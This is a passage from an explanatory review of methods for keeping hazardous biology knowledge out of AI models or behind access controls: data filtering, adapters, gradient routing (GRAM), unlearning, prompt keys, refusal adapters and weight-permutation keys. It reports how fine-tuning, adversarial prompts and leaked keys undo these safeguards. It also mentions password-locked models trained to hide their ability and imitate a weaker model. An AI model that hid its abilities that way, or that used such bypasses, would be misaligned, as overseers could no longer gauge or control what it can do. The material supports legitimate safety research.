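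These results don't show how well Evo 2 would have performed with the viral data, because nobody trained that version. Maiwald and colleagues made this comparison with smaller protein models, training five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. They used each model to rank mutations by their effect, then measured how closely the rankings correlated with laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement.

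Filtering lowered the largest model's correlation on viral proteins by 0.124 but made almost no difference on other proteins. The effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it, while correlation on other proteins rose equally in both cases. This is encouraging for developers of large models, who might otherwise expect a more capable model to make up for the missing data by itself.

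However, the average combines very different results for different viruses. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV and the one the unfiltered models handled best. There was almost no loss for the influenza family. ESM-2, the design Maiwald and colleagues used, is relatively poor at predicting viral proteins even without filtering, so there was little ability to remove. They also trained each model only once and measured skill at prediction, which isn't the same as the ability to cause harm.

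Maiwald and colleagues then restored nearly all the lost performance by training the filtered models on the missing proteins, which cost less than $80 in computing even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models. Black and colleagues also found that fine-tuning could restore some of what Evo 2's developers had excluded.

Here, public databases hold most of the relevant sequences, so the data scarcity that O'Brien and colleagues were counting on is mostly absent. Filtering a biological model before releasing its weights openly therefore makes misuse slower and more demanding, but the developer can't decide who eventually gets the capability. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reaches a similar conclusion and adds that retraining a model has historically taken time and skill. AI coding agents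 may now supply much of that skill.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the models or to the data may be necessary. Their results give some support for controlling data, because their models needed examples from a virus family to perform well on that family and didn't learn much about it from other families.

### Training a second model or a branch

Restoring the knowledge for a vetted scientist is technically much the same as restoring it without permission. So the easier it is to add the knowledge back, the less protection filtering gives once the weights are public. The developer's main advantage over someone acting without permission is having the removed documents, already sorted and labelled.

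The most complete solution is to train a second model on all the data and let only vetted users access it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call separately trained models the gold standard, but consider them far too expensive for large models because each combination of capabilities needs its own training run. With four restricted fields, a provider would need 16 models to cover every combination. Training only two, one with none of the restricted knowledge and one with all of it, would save money, but a vetted virologist would then also get the material on cybersecurity and nuclear physics.

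The full model has every capability it could have gained from its training data. However, the developer has to protect the model's weights as carefully as the dangerous documents, and would lose control of any copy it gave to a laboratory that needs to work offline.

The ESM3 family resembles this arrangement. ESM3-open was trained without the viral sequences used to train the larger models. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* announces a hosted service that gives academic and industry scientists access to some of the company's models.

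Model branching avoids most of the repeated training. The developer trains one base model on filtered data, makes a copy for each restricted field and fine-tunes each copy on documents from that field, mixed with general text to preserve what the base model learned. In one of the experiments by Roland and colleagues, there were 16 billion tokens of general data and about 40 million for each of four restricted fields, so the branches needed little new material. The developer still has to run every branch as a separate model, which is wasteful if only a few dozen people use that branch.

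The protein experiments suggest that a branch can recover almost all of the withheld capability. After retraining on viral sequences, the largest filtered model performed nearly the same as one trained on them from the start, even when Maiwald and colleagues trained both further on laboratory results. Retraining made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was far smaller than the gain on viral ones. Language models may be harder to restore, given how much text the models in *Deep Ignorance* could be trained on before they recovered the filtered knowledge.

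A branch can also restore only what the developer kept for it. If a keyword filter drops a long document because of two suspicious words, the model loses the rest of the document too, and fine-tuning on a narrow set of virology papers won't bring it back. The developer has to guard those papers as well as the branch. If the base model is public, anyone who steals the papers can make their own branch.

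### Adding a part for each field

With adapters, the provider runs one base model and attaches the extra weights for a field only when a user is entitled to them. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for organisations whose employees have different access rights. In its example, a cardiologist and a hospital finance officer both ask how much the average cardiac visit costs. The system finds the adapters most relevant to the question, excludes those the user isn't allowed to use and applies the most relevant one that remains. The cardiologist gets an answer based on patient records, and the finance officer gets one based on payroll and supply costs.

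They tested the idea on four models with about 7 billion parameters each, using pages from 21 websites and one adapter per site. Each model received the first half of a page and predicted the second. Perplexity was between 1.9 and 4.2 with the right site's adapter and between 15 and 68 without it.

The size of that gap is a little misleading. The model without access used an adapter for another website, which may have done worse than no adapter. The test also measured memory of particular web pages, which is very different from skill in virology. And the base models hadn't had the restricted subjects filtered out, though withholding an adapter can only restrict knowledge the base model doesn't already have.

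The main benefit is that adapters take little computing power to train and update. Fleshman and colleagues trained each one on a single graphics processor, and an organisation that has to delete some documents needs to retrain only the adapter that learned from them. But the system picked the right adapter only 69% to 81% of the time, and combining adapters worked badly. With one of the models, perplexity rose from 3.1 with a single adapter to 588 with two. This could be a problem for a vaccine researcher whose question involves both virology and immunology, if the provider keeps those in separate adapters.

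An adapter is also small, easy to copy, and works with any copy of the base model, so one leaked file could undo the restriction on a public model. Roland and colleagues caution that adapters may be too small to hold everything a model would learn about a field in pre-training. They tested this limit by comparing adapters with filtering and built-in modules.

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) used larger parts, which can hold more. They built a model from separately trained "experts", sections of a network that specialise in different data, so that organisations could contribute private data without handing it over. Each organisation receives a public model, freezes it and trains a new expert alongside it on its own documents. Because every expert learns to work with the same frozen model, the experts can be combined afterwards without any joint training. A component called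 a router then sends each token to the most suitable experts and combines their outputs. Removing an expert removes everything the model learned from that organisation's data.

Shi and colleagues trained the public model on a trillion tokens and each of seven experts on another 50 billion. The combined model averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model, and scored 48.5 on mathematics, compared with 8.2. When they removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news but did about as well on unrelated tasks. A provider could use the same mechanism to switch on a virology expert for approved accounts, though the researchers didn't test dangerous subjects.

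Each expert takes much more computing to train than an adapter, and a version with three experts needed two and a half times as much computing per answer as an ordinary model of the base size. Training the parts separately also lowers performance. In a smaller experiment, the combined model averaged 47.8, while a model trained on all the data together averaged 51.5, though it used about twice the training compute.

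The experts need guarding both because of what they can do and because people may be able to extract their training documents. Shi and colleagues sampled mathematics documents and could recover close copies of 0.7% of them from the combined model, compared with 0.1% from a model that had not been trained on them. They consider this tolerable for most data and recommend additional privacy protection for sensitive material. Recovering even a small fraction of documents about dangerous pathogens might be too much.

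### Supplying the documents when they are needed

A provider that hosts its model can restore the knowledge without retraining. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the dual-use documents in a database and letting the filtered model search it only for trusted users. This relies on the model's ability to use text it is given, which weakens filtering in an open-weight model but is useful here. The provider can add or withdraw a document at any time, and needs only a search system and the extra computing for longer prompts. It must protect both the database, which collects the most sensitive material in one place, and the check that decides which accounts can reach it.

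Documents are a weaker substitute for training when a task requires expertise. O'Brien and colleagues had asked Claude to write questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract at hand. The filtered models' good scores therefore show that they can find an answer in a text, but not that they could plan an experiment or notice what is wrong with one. A vaccine researcher might get a reliable summary of the literature from such a model and still need a model trained in virology for harder work. The provider also could not use circuit breaking, at least for trusted users, because it stops the model from using the documents.

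## Can one model hold dangerous knowledge in parts that switch off?

A developer can train a model on dangerous documents, rather than leaving them out, and control where in the model the knowledge is stored. If most of what the model learns about virology is in one small group of weights, the developer can delete that group from the public version and keep it in a version for an approved vaccine researcher, without a second training run. Ordinary training doesn't produce such a group because it spreads knowledge across the whole network.

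### Gradient routing

During training, the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm works backwards from the error to calculate how changing each weight would affect that error. The result for each weight is its gradient, which determines how far and in which direction training moves the weight.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) changes this step for selected data by multiplying the gradients by a mask, in which a value of 1 lets an update through and 0 blocks it. If the mask for a text about viruses is 0 everywhere except in one region of the network, only that region learns from the text, although the whole network still helps predict it.

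The researchers tested this on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. The model had to forget stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. The researchers added extra neurons (processing units) to some layers, steered what the model learned from those stories into the new neurons, and deleted these neurons after training. When they had labelled only some of the forest stories, this removed more of the subject than filtering the labelled stories out of the training data. When they had labelled all of them, filtering made the subject hardest to restore by retraining. With routing, the model also got worse at the other stories as the amount of routed data grew.

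Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage when labels are missing to an effect they call absorption. Once the labelled stories have made the extra neurons good at predicting forest stories, those neurons also help predict the unlabelled ones. This leaves less error to correct, so training changes the rest of the network less. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to one position in the internal state, and related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same position. With filtering, by contrast, a dangerous document that the filter misses trains the entire model.

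The researchers also tested the method on virology, in a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's loss (its prediction error) on ordinary web text even more than on virology. The researchers then repaired the model with a little web text and retrained it on two virology documents. After that, its loss was still 0.182 higher than before on virology, but only 0.032 higher on web text. Excluding the 20 routed words from the calculation lowered the virology figure only to 0.171, so the method had removed more than vocabulary. This is a good result for such a crude selection of words, but a provider could hardly switch capabilities on and off in a model that needs repair after every deletion.

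### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* presents selective gradient masking, a refinement of Cloud and colleagues' method. The earlier method blocked the error signal on its way back through the network, which also altered what other weights learned. The newer one calculates all the gradients normally and then discards the updates to the protected weights. When the model trains on text labelled harmless, the method also sets the removable weights to zero so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.

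The researchers measured how much knowledge leaks past the removable part by training a small model on stories in English and Spanish and then removing the Spanish. They had left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. Afterwards, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leak was equivalent to less than 1% of the unlabelled text. The leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is promising, though even the largest is tiny.

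They then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, as many as for the model in that study trained on strictly filtered data. On general subjects, the model performed as if it had received about 5% less training.

However, access control also requires a model that works well for approved users. With the biology part still in place, this model performed on biology as if it had received only 15% of the normal training, so a vetted biologist would have got a model with little knowledge of the subject. Looser masking raised that figure to 70%, but more biology knowledge then remained after the biology part was removed.

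### How GRAM works

Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), published in July 2026, to serve both kinds of user. A language model consists of a stack of blocks, each containing a wide layer of neurons. GRAM keeps a large core in each of these layers and adds one small module beside it for every restricted field. With four fields, Roland and colleagues calculate the layer's output like this:

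output = E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + m₃E₃(x) + m₄E₄(x) + m₅E₅(x)

Here x is the layer's input, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E₅ are the modules. Each m is 1 if the provider has switched that module on and 0 if not. The core is always on. In GRAM the provider sets the switches, whereas FlexOlmo's router picks experts for each token. Four switches have 2⁴ = 16 possible settings, so one training run produces 16 capability profiles.

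The training rules depend on the kind of text:

- **Text from a restricted field.** The core and the field's module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the text, and the core learns from it only some of the time.
- **General text.** The core makes the prediction and learns from it. Some of the time, a randomly chosen module joins in and learns too.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the simplest case, in which the core is frozen whenever the model trains on data from a restricted field. In the experiment with real scientific fields, however, the core learned from about half of the batches of restricted data. Letting it learn more often makes the model better at the field when the module is on, but leaves more of that knowledge in the model when the module is off, so the developer has to choose a balance.

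General training includes random modules because, without them, the core of a small test model worked well alone but noticeably worse once a module was on. The modules had never seen general text.

A switch can also take a value between 0 and 1. As Roland and colleagues raised the value for one field, the model improved smoothly in that field and performed the same on general text. A provider could in principle use this to offer partial access, but nobody has shown what a user could do with a partly switched-on virology module.

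### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues compare each model with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data. They find the point in the baseline's training when it predicted a given kind of text as well as the model being compared. The compute ratio is the fraction of the full training run completed by that point.

Suppose the baseline trained for 10,000 steps. If GRAM with its virology module off predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 6,000 steps, its compute ratio for virology is 0.6. A provider wants a ratio near 1 for fields the user may access and a low ratio for the others.

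A ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that the model has 60% of the knowledge or is 40% less dangerous. Prediction improves quickly early in training and slowly later, so the last 4,000 steps may lower the loss only slightly. The ratio for a removed field also stays well above 0, because the core can still predict the grammar and everyday words in a virology paper.

### Stories, scientific fields and larger models

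The first experiment trained a model with 26 million parameters on two million children's stories covering 48 topics. Four topics had their own modules, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline. The model scored 0.95 on average on the topics it was supposed to keep, compared with 0.96 for models trained separately on filtered data. On removed topics, it scored 0.77 and the filtered models scored 0.78.

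The researchers also gave the model the start of a story in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home. With the alien module on, the model continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard. When they switched the module off, the model still told a story, but about tiny robots working in the fields.

The second experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and more realistic fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. The general data included ordinary scientific papers in the same format as the restricted ones, so that a model without virology would not score badly just because it had never seen how a paper is laid out. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering for general text, the fields it kept and the fields it removed. With the virology module fully on, its virology score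 was about 0.98.

In the third experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more text for the larger ones. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. Both methods fell further behind the baseline on removed fields as the models grew.

Roland and colleagues caution that the scores are relative to a baseline of the same size, and that the larger models were still better at the removed fields than the smaller ones in absolute terms. Although removal takes away a larger share of what a larger model could have learned, a large public model may still know more about virology than a small one.

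There is also less evidence for the largest models, because the researchers ran each method only once at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. GRAM's score for retained virology was unexpectedly high at 5 billion. They attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients at that size, and their graph includes a guess at the correct value.

### Filtering, adapters and unlearning compared

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering, with adapters trained on top of a filtered model, and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about a subject. The table compares the methods in the experiments with real fields. The last column gives the compute ratio for removed fields, where lower is better.

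| Method | Training for five profiles | Several fields at once | Small recovery test | Removed fields, half the data labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Five full runs | Another run for each combination | Resisted well | 0.85 |
| Adapters | One run's worth of computing | Worse in every field | Resisted well | 0.85 |
| GRAM | One run | Virology as good as on its own | Resisted well | 0.60 |
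| MaxEnt | One run's worth of computing, but five models to store | Not tested | Mostly recovered | Not tested |

Adapters did about as well as GRAM when the data was fully labelled and each user needed only one field. They also performed similarly at all seven model sizes. Building GRAM's modules as adapters instead of extra neurons barely changed the results, so any differences between the two methods come from the training procedure.

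Adapters look like the simpler choice for a provider whose customers each need a single field. The provider can add an adapter to a finished model but must plan for GRAM before training starts. However, the test conditions favoured adapters, because each had so little specialised text to learn from that it was unlikely to run out of capacity.

GRAM had a clear advantage over adapters when users needed several fields. Its virology score stayed the same with all four modules on, while switching on all four adapters lowered the scores in every field. This would matter to a biosecurity laboratory that also wants help defending its computers. Roland and colleagues don't have a good explanation for the difference, since they never trained GRAM with all its modules on in this experiment.

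The test with missing labels may matter more, because no developer can label hundreds of millions of documents perfectly. The researchers hid the labels of half the data for a model with 400 million parameters. Filtering and adapters had to treat the unlabelled documents as general text. GRAM switched on all its modules for those documents and let every part learn. Much of the restricted knowledge still collected in the right modules, as expected from absorption. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99 for filtering.

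The researchers had hidden the labels at random, so the unlabelled virology papers resembled the labelled ones. A real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of document, such as a paper on another subject with one hazardous passage. These might look too different from the labelled papers for the module to absorb them. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question. They also had to use much smaller modules to get good results in the test with hidden labels.

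### Why unlearning is weak

In the experiment with children's stories, MaxEnt reduced the score for removed topics to 0.84, but a short round of fine-tuning brought it back to 0.98. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, found the same weakness in much larger models. They applied nine unlearning methods to three open-weight models, including a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed.

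Of the nine methods, RMU worked best on Qwen3.5's biology knowledge. It pushes the model's internal activity towards a random direction whenever the model processes hazardous text. RMU lowered the score on WMDP-Bio, the proxy test for knowledge about biological weapons, from 83.2% to 44.1%. After the fine-tuning, which wasn't intended to restore biology knowledge, the score rose to 78.3%. Jin and colleagues give the same explanation as Sondej, that these methods edit weights which general abilities also depend on.

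Jin and colleagues' own method, REX, moves hazardous knowledge into removable parts after the model's original training. It works on models that, like FlexOlmo, contain many experts and a router. The researchers copy the experts used more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. They train the copies on hazardous text and the originals on ordinary text, then remove the copies. A light round of RMU suppresses the hazardous knowledge that remains.

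Qwen3.5 scored 80.8% on WMDP-Bio with the extra experts and 32.4% without them. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 80.1% to 77.2%. GRAM's experiments measured only how well the models predicted text, so these results are useful evidence that removable parts also affect a model's answers.

The evidence that the removal lasts is more mixed. Jin and colleagues report a score of only 42.8% after the same fine-tuning that undid RMU. However, they kept the extra experts attached during fine-tuning, so those experts absorbed much of the relevant learning, and then deleted them. This is a fair test for a developer who finishes training before release, but people who download the public version would fine-tune it without the extra experts.

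When the researchers fine-tuned the public version directly, its score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%, almost exactly the 62.9% it had scored after they removed the experts and before they applied RMU. In this case, fine-tuning undid RMU's effect, while the effect of removing the experts seems to have lasted. The same happened on biology in one of the other two models. Part of RMU's effect survived on biology in the third model and on cybersecurity in all three.

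### What is still unknown about GRAM

In Roland and colleagues' recovery test, the attacker had only about half a million tokens for each removed field, or 1.3% of the 800-million-parameter model's training data in that field. O'Brien and colleagues used up to 300 million tokens to test filtered models. Roland and colleagues say their test models a limited attacker, and they expect that more data would restore part of the knowledge. They also used the same amount of text for every model size, which partly explains why the larger models, trained on far more data, seemed harder to restore.

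It is also unclear how well GRAM would work in a finished product. Developers train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which might strengthen or blur the separation between the core and its modules. The results for REX suggest keeping the removable parts attached during this stage, but they may not apply to GRAM, which lacks REX's router for sending hazardous text to those parts.

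GRAM hasn't been used in any Claude model, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, is "not sure it ever will be." Roland and colleagues admit GRAM would add complexity that companies may prefer to avoid.

Some of these doubts came up before GRAM existed. The online essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* argues for routing because it can work with imperfect labels and one model can serve many kinds of user. With 16 categories of dangerous knowledge, filtering would need 65,536 models to cover every combination. The essay adds that a developer could monitor a module to see when the model uses dangerous knowledge, which isn't possible if that knowledge is spread across the network.

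One commenter replied that leading companies care most about performance, where routing did worse than filtering, and that the evidence from recovery tests was also weaker. The commenter thought routing's main benefit was that developers could use it when they couldn't label everything. GRAM's results largely resolve the concern about performance, at least in small models, but the concern about recovery tests remains.

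Another commenter thought that what the designated weights learned would pass back to earlier layers, and gave a 63% chance that the network as a whole would still learn a significant amount. GRAM can prevent this by freezing the core, but the main experiment froze it only half the time. GRAM's scores were still close to those of filtered models, so probably little knowledge spread this way.

### Entanglement with ordinary science

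Filtering, unlearning and removable modules all depend on separating dangerous knowledge from the rest. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of what someone needs to know to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology. If a developer removes only the material about weapons, the model may learn enough from general sources to fill the gap, but removing everything relevant makes the model useless for biology.

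Cloud and colleagues hope that routing can isolate a smaller set of abilities than filtering. But they accept that removing one capability may unavoidably damage others that depend on the same knowledge. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in unlearning, where hazardous and harmless tasks share vocabulary and patterns of reasoning, so suppressing one harms the other.

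REX was more durable than RMU alone, but it did far more harm to neighbouring science. When Jin and colleagues used REX to remove hazardous biology, biology and health accounted for 57% to 75% of the lost points on MMLU, though they make up only 15% of its questions. REX's public version of one model, Intern-S2, scored 68.2% on those subjects, while a version that had gone through only the RMU step scored 85.8%. The two versions scored almost the same on all other subjects.

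The Wikipedia experiment had a similar result. After selective gradient masking removed biology, the model performed on medicine, chemistry and environmental science as if it had lost 38% of its training. The equivalent figure was 7% for a filter that removed only the biology articles, and 67% for a stricter filter that also removed the neighbouring subjects.

Access control makes this damage easier to accept, because approved users can get the lost knowledge back. GRAM's virology module holds what the model learned from virology papers, whether or not they were dangerous, so the developer doesn't have to separate dangerous virology from harmless virology exactly. A vetted vaccine researcher gets the whole field, but a student without approval loses the harmless part too.

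This solution doesn't work if a dangerous capability depends on a skill that everybody needs. For example, if a provider moved programming into a module to restrict the writing of exploits, the public model would be a bad programmer. Jin and colleagues removed much of their models' cybersecurity knowledge with little loss on most general tests, but they measured that knowledge with multiple-choice questions and didn't test whether the models could still write software. Roland and colleagues think a clean separation may be impossible for some capabilities, whatever the method. Anthropic calls this a deeper open problem, and filtering has the same problem.

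### Looking it up or working it out

Even after dangerous knowledge is cleanly removed from a model, the model may still be able to use that knowledge if it gets it from another source. Models trained on filtered data could answer questions about biology papers when researchers put the abstracts in the prompt. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, selective gradient masking probably has the same weakness. The paper recommends combining the method with other protections.

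A reader on LessWrong, an online forum where Roland and colleagues also posted their work, asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can keep learning and work out whatever knowledge is missing. The reply was that it would, because keeping the knowledge out of the model is at least as good as leaving it in. If a user has to feed a hosted model large amounts of virology, the provider can monitor that material and step in before the model produces dangerous instructions, and the user has to pay to process millions of extra tokens.

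This is a reasonable defence of GRAM for hosted models, since someone who uploads a library of virology papers is easier to notice than someone who asks a single question. It is weaker for open-weight models, because nobody monitors what people do with their own copies, though an attacker still has to find the right papers and supply them.

The reply also doesn't cover a model that works out the answer from general science it learned in training, without any suspicious upload, and none of these experiments tested for that. But in Roland and colleagues' study, larger models predicted text from the removed fields better than smaller ones did, which suggests that general ability can make up for some of the missing knowledge. If so, a developer may have to remove more of the surrounding science from each new generation of models to keep withholding the same capability.

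## Can a downloadable model keep a capability locked behind a key?

A developer can delete a virology module before publishing a model, but a vaccine researcher who wants to run the full model in a private laboratory then needs a separate file. The developer could instead publish one set of weights with the restricted capability locked and give approved users a key. But the lock would have to hold on computers the developer can't monitor, for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

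### Why open weights are the hard case

A developer that publishes weights gives up the monitoring and other controls that a hosted service allows. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the question is then whether anyone can still control what people do with the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes open release as irreversible. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote the framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models.

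An ordinary open release reaches everyone at once, so the developer can't vet users. Running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so few people can remove the safeguards themselves. But Tse and colleagues note that a single capable team can remove them and publish the altered model for everyone else to use. They therefore recommend a lower threshold for treating a capability as dangerous in an open-weight model than in a hosted one.

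Open models have come close to that level in biology. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological risk, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

A developer who wants both vetting and open weights can start with vetted access and release the weights later. Vetted security partners first tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. Broader access and an API followed, and the weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete. This sequence gives the developer time to find problems, but any restriction ends once the weights are released.

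Casper and colleagues discuss two ways to keep some control over a copy that runs elsewhere. Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer run an encrypted model, while only the developer can encrypt the inputs. Casper and colleagues expect both to be useful only in niche applications, because hardware locking needs highly specialised equipment and existing tools for homomorphic encryption can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. Both methods lock the whole model, as do those in Shevlane's survey.

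### Passwords in the prompt

The simplest key is a password that the user includes in the prompt. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. One model with 7 billion parameters wrote good code when given the password, but without it copied the poor answers of a model with 1 billion.

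Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, but these tests can miss an ability that a model has but doesn't display. Researchers built password-locked models to study this problem, not to protect anything. They knew what each model could do with its password, so they could measure how much of that ability a testing method brought out without it. They found that modest retraining can undo such locks. That is reassuring for a developer testing its own model, but it makes a password poor protection for a model whose weights are public.

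Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed the key in *SudoLM* to control access. It is a string of ten random tokens that an approved user puts in the system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation). For each restricted question, the training data contains a detailed answer and a refusal. The model learns to prefer the answer when the key is present and the refusal otherwise.

In one test, researchers locked medical knowledge, using about 7,300 questions that patients had asked doctors on an online forum. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 correctly answered or refused 99.8% of the time. The lock hardly affected quality. GPT-4 gave the unlocked medical answers a score of 92.5, compared with 91.8 for answers from a model trained on the same material without a lock. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 65.2 to 63.9.

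A second test used a set of invented authors and locked facts about a tenth of them. Accuracy was between 94.8% and 98.1% across three models, but a model that ignored the lock and answered everything would have scored 90.9%.

Liu and colleagues also tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every time. Thirty guesses are a weak test, though nobody is likely to guess ten random tokens. A more realistic danger is that an approved user passes the key on. The researchers acknowledge this, and that their system has only one fixed key and two levels of access. A company hosting the model could reduce the danger by inserting the key itself for approved accounts, so that users never see it, but a developer can't do that for a model that runs on somebody else's computer.

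### Adapters that refuse

*Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) starts with a model that has every ability and, instead of using a secret key, attaches an adapter for each feature the user isn't entitled to. Each adapter makes the model refuse requests for that feature, whereas the adapters in AdapterSwap supplied the restricted knowledge. Locket is meant to let a company charge separately for features such as mathematics or coding.

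Combining several of these adapters initially made a model refuse everything. He and colleagues fixed this by limiting the combination's strength. They tested four features (mathematics, database queries, summarising and general knowledge) on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models refused every ordinary question about a locked feature, and performance on the other features fell by no more than 7%. Adversarial prompts got past Locket at most 5% of the time, compared with up to 97% for a password lock. However, the researchers counted any reply without words such as "sorry" or "unable" as a success for the attacker, so these figures measure how often the model refused, not how useful its answers were.

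Locket might suit a provider that hosts one model and wants to give users different sets of capabilities, since attaching an adapter takes about a second when a user logs in. It doesn't secure a model whose weights are public, because anyone with the files could run the model without the adapters that make it refuse. Throughout, He and colleagues assume that users reach the model only through a service.

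### A key that rearranges the weights

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel et al., June 2026) proposes a lock designed for public weights. Its Tiered Language Models (TLMs) use a key that changes the model itself instead of the prompt.

The key is a list of swaps between parts of the model. Each layer of a language model contains neurons and attention heads, and the heads relate the words in a text to one another. Applying the key swaps some heads with heads in other layers, and some neurons with neurons in other layers. In a model with 650 million parameters, the key lists 5 swaps of heads and 2,742 swaps of neurons, which together involve about 5% of the weights. The values of the weights stay the same, but the model calculates something different because each swapped part now works on different inputs.

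A developer can't add such a key to a finished model. When the researchers rearranged 5% of the weights in Qwen-3-8B, an ordinary model, its MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. A TLM therefore has to learn to work in both arrangements from the start.

In the first stage of training, the public and keyed versions both learn from the same public text. Training updates the swappable 5% of the weights using only the keyed version's errors, and the other 95% using errors from both versions. Because the swappable weights aren't adjusted to help the public version, that version comes to depend mainly on the other 95%, so later changes to the swappable weights do little harm to its performance.

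In the second stage, the developer freezes the 95% and trains the swappable weights on the restricted material, with the key applied. The training minimises this sum:

total loss = L(keyed version, restricted data) + β × D(public version before, public version now)

L is the keyed version's prediction error. D measures how far the public version's predictions on public text have moved since the first stage, and β sets how heavily the training penalises that movement. The main experiments used a β of 0.1. A higher β keeps the public version more stable, but the keyed version learns less.

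Under this design, the key locks only what the model learns in the second stage. Both versions learn whatever is in the public text, so a developer who wanted to lock virology would first have to filter it out of that text and face the labelling difficulties that filtering involves.

### What the keyed and public versions could do

El Feghali and colleagues trained TLMs with 180 million and 650 million parameters on English web pages. They then used three harmless stand-ins for a dangerous capability.

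The first was a new language. They trained the larger model's keyed version on 4 billion tokens of Spanish, and it became steadily better at predicting Spanish without getting worse at English. The public version got no better at Spanish and no worse at English. The results for Portuguese were much the same.

The second was the ability to follow instructions, again in the larger model. Another AI model judged the replies, and the keyed version's win rate rose from about 50% to above 85% within 500 steps of training. The public version's fell to about 15%. The two figures add up to roughly 100%, so the judge was probably comparing the versions with each other. If so, the 85% is clear evidence of a gap between them but little evidence of how good the keyed version was.

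For the third, they wrote biographies of 400 invented people, each with an age, profession, hobby and salary, and trained the smaller model on them. The keyed version recalled all 400 perfectly, while the public version recalled none at any point in training.

A TLM can also have several tiers. The researchers gave a model with 180 million parameters three keys, each covering a different 5% of its weights, and used them to lock German, Turkish and Spanish in turn. Each version learned its language, and later training did not erase the languages locked earlier. The tiers are cumulative, so a user at the third tier also gets the first two. This would suit a scheme with rising levels of clearance, like Anthropic's cyber programme, better than one with separate fields, because a virologist on the top tier would also get whatever the developer had locked below it. GRAM, by contrast, can switch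 each field on independently.

### Training cost and key size

Training both versions at every step roughly doubles the computation needed for pre-training. In a separate set of runs with the smaller model, the researchers trained the keyed version only at every twentieth step, which added about 5% to the computation. After the second stage, those keyed versions performed almost as well on the restricted data as ones trained at every step. The public version also needs about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same level. If both figures hold for larger models, the method would add around 11% to the computation in total, far less than training a second model would.

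The key is tiny because it records only positions. For the 180-million-parameter model, it could fit in about 6 kilobytes, while an adapter that performed about as well on Spanish takes up 3 megabytes, 560 times as much. For a 100-billion-parameter model, the researchers calculate 266 kilobytes for the key and 1.9 gigabytes for the adapter. These sizes are theoretical minimums, and the researchers' own key files are larger.

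### How well the lock held

El Feghali and colleagues tested three attacks by an attacker with the weights but not the full key. In the first, the attacker trained the public version on half of the invented biographies. The model learned that half but recalled nothing from the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. It did no better than models that had never seen any of the biographies.

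This is good evidence that the training didn't draw out the hidden facts. But the researchers had assigned the details at random, so one invented person's details don't help to predict another's. Virology is different, because someone who learns half of the field can work out some of the rest. The key also can't stop anyone from teaching the public version virology from scratch, a weakness that filtered models share.

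In the second test, the attacker had part of the key. Recall stayed near zero until the attacker knew more than 90% of the swaps, and then rose steeply. The researchers averaged results over 100 random selections of swaps for each fraction, so this finding is fairly reliable for memorised facts. They didn't repeat the test with Spanish or instruction-following, where a partial key might restore some of the ability.

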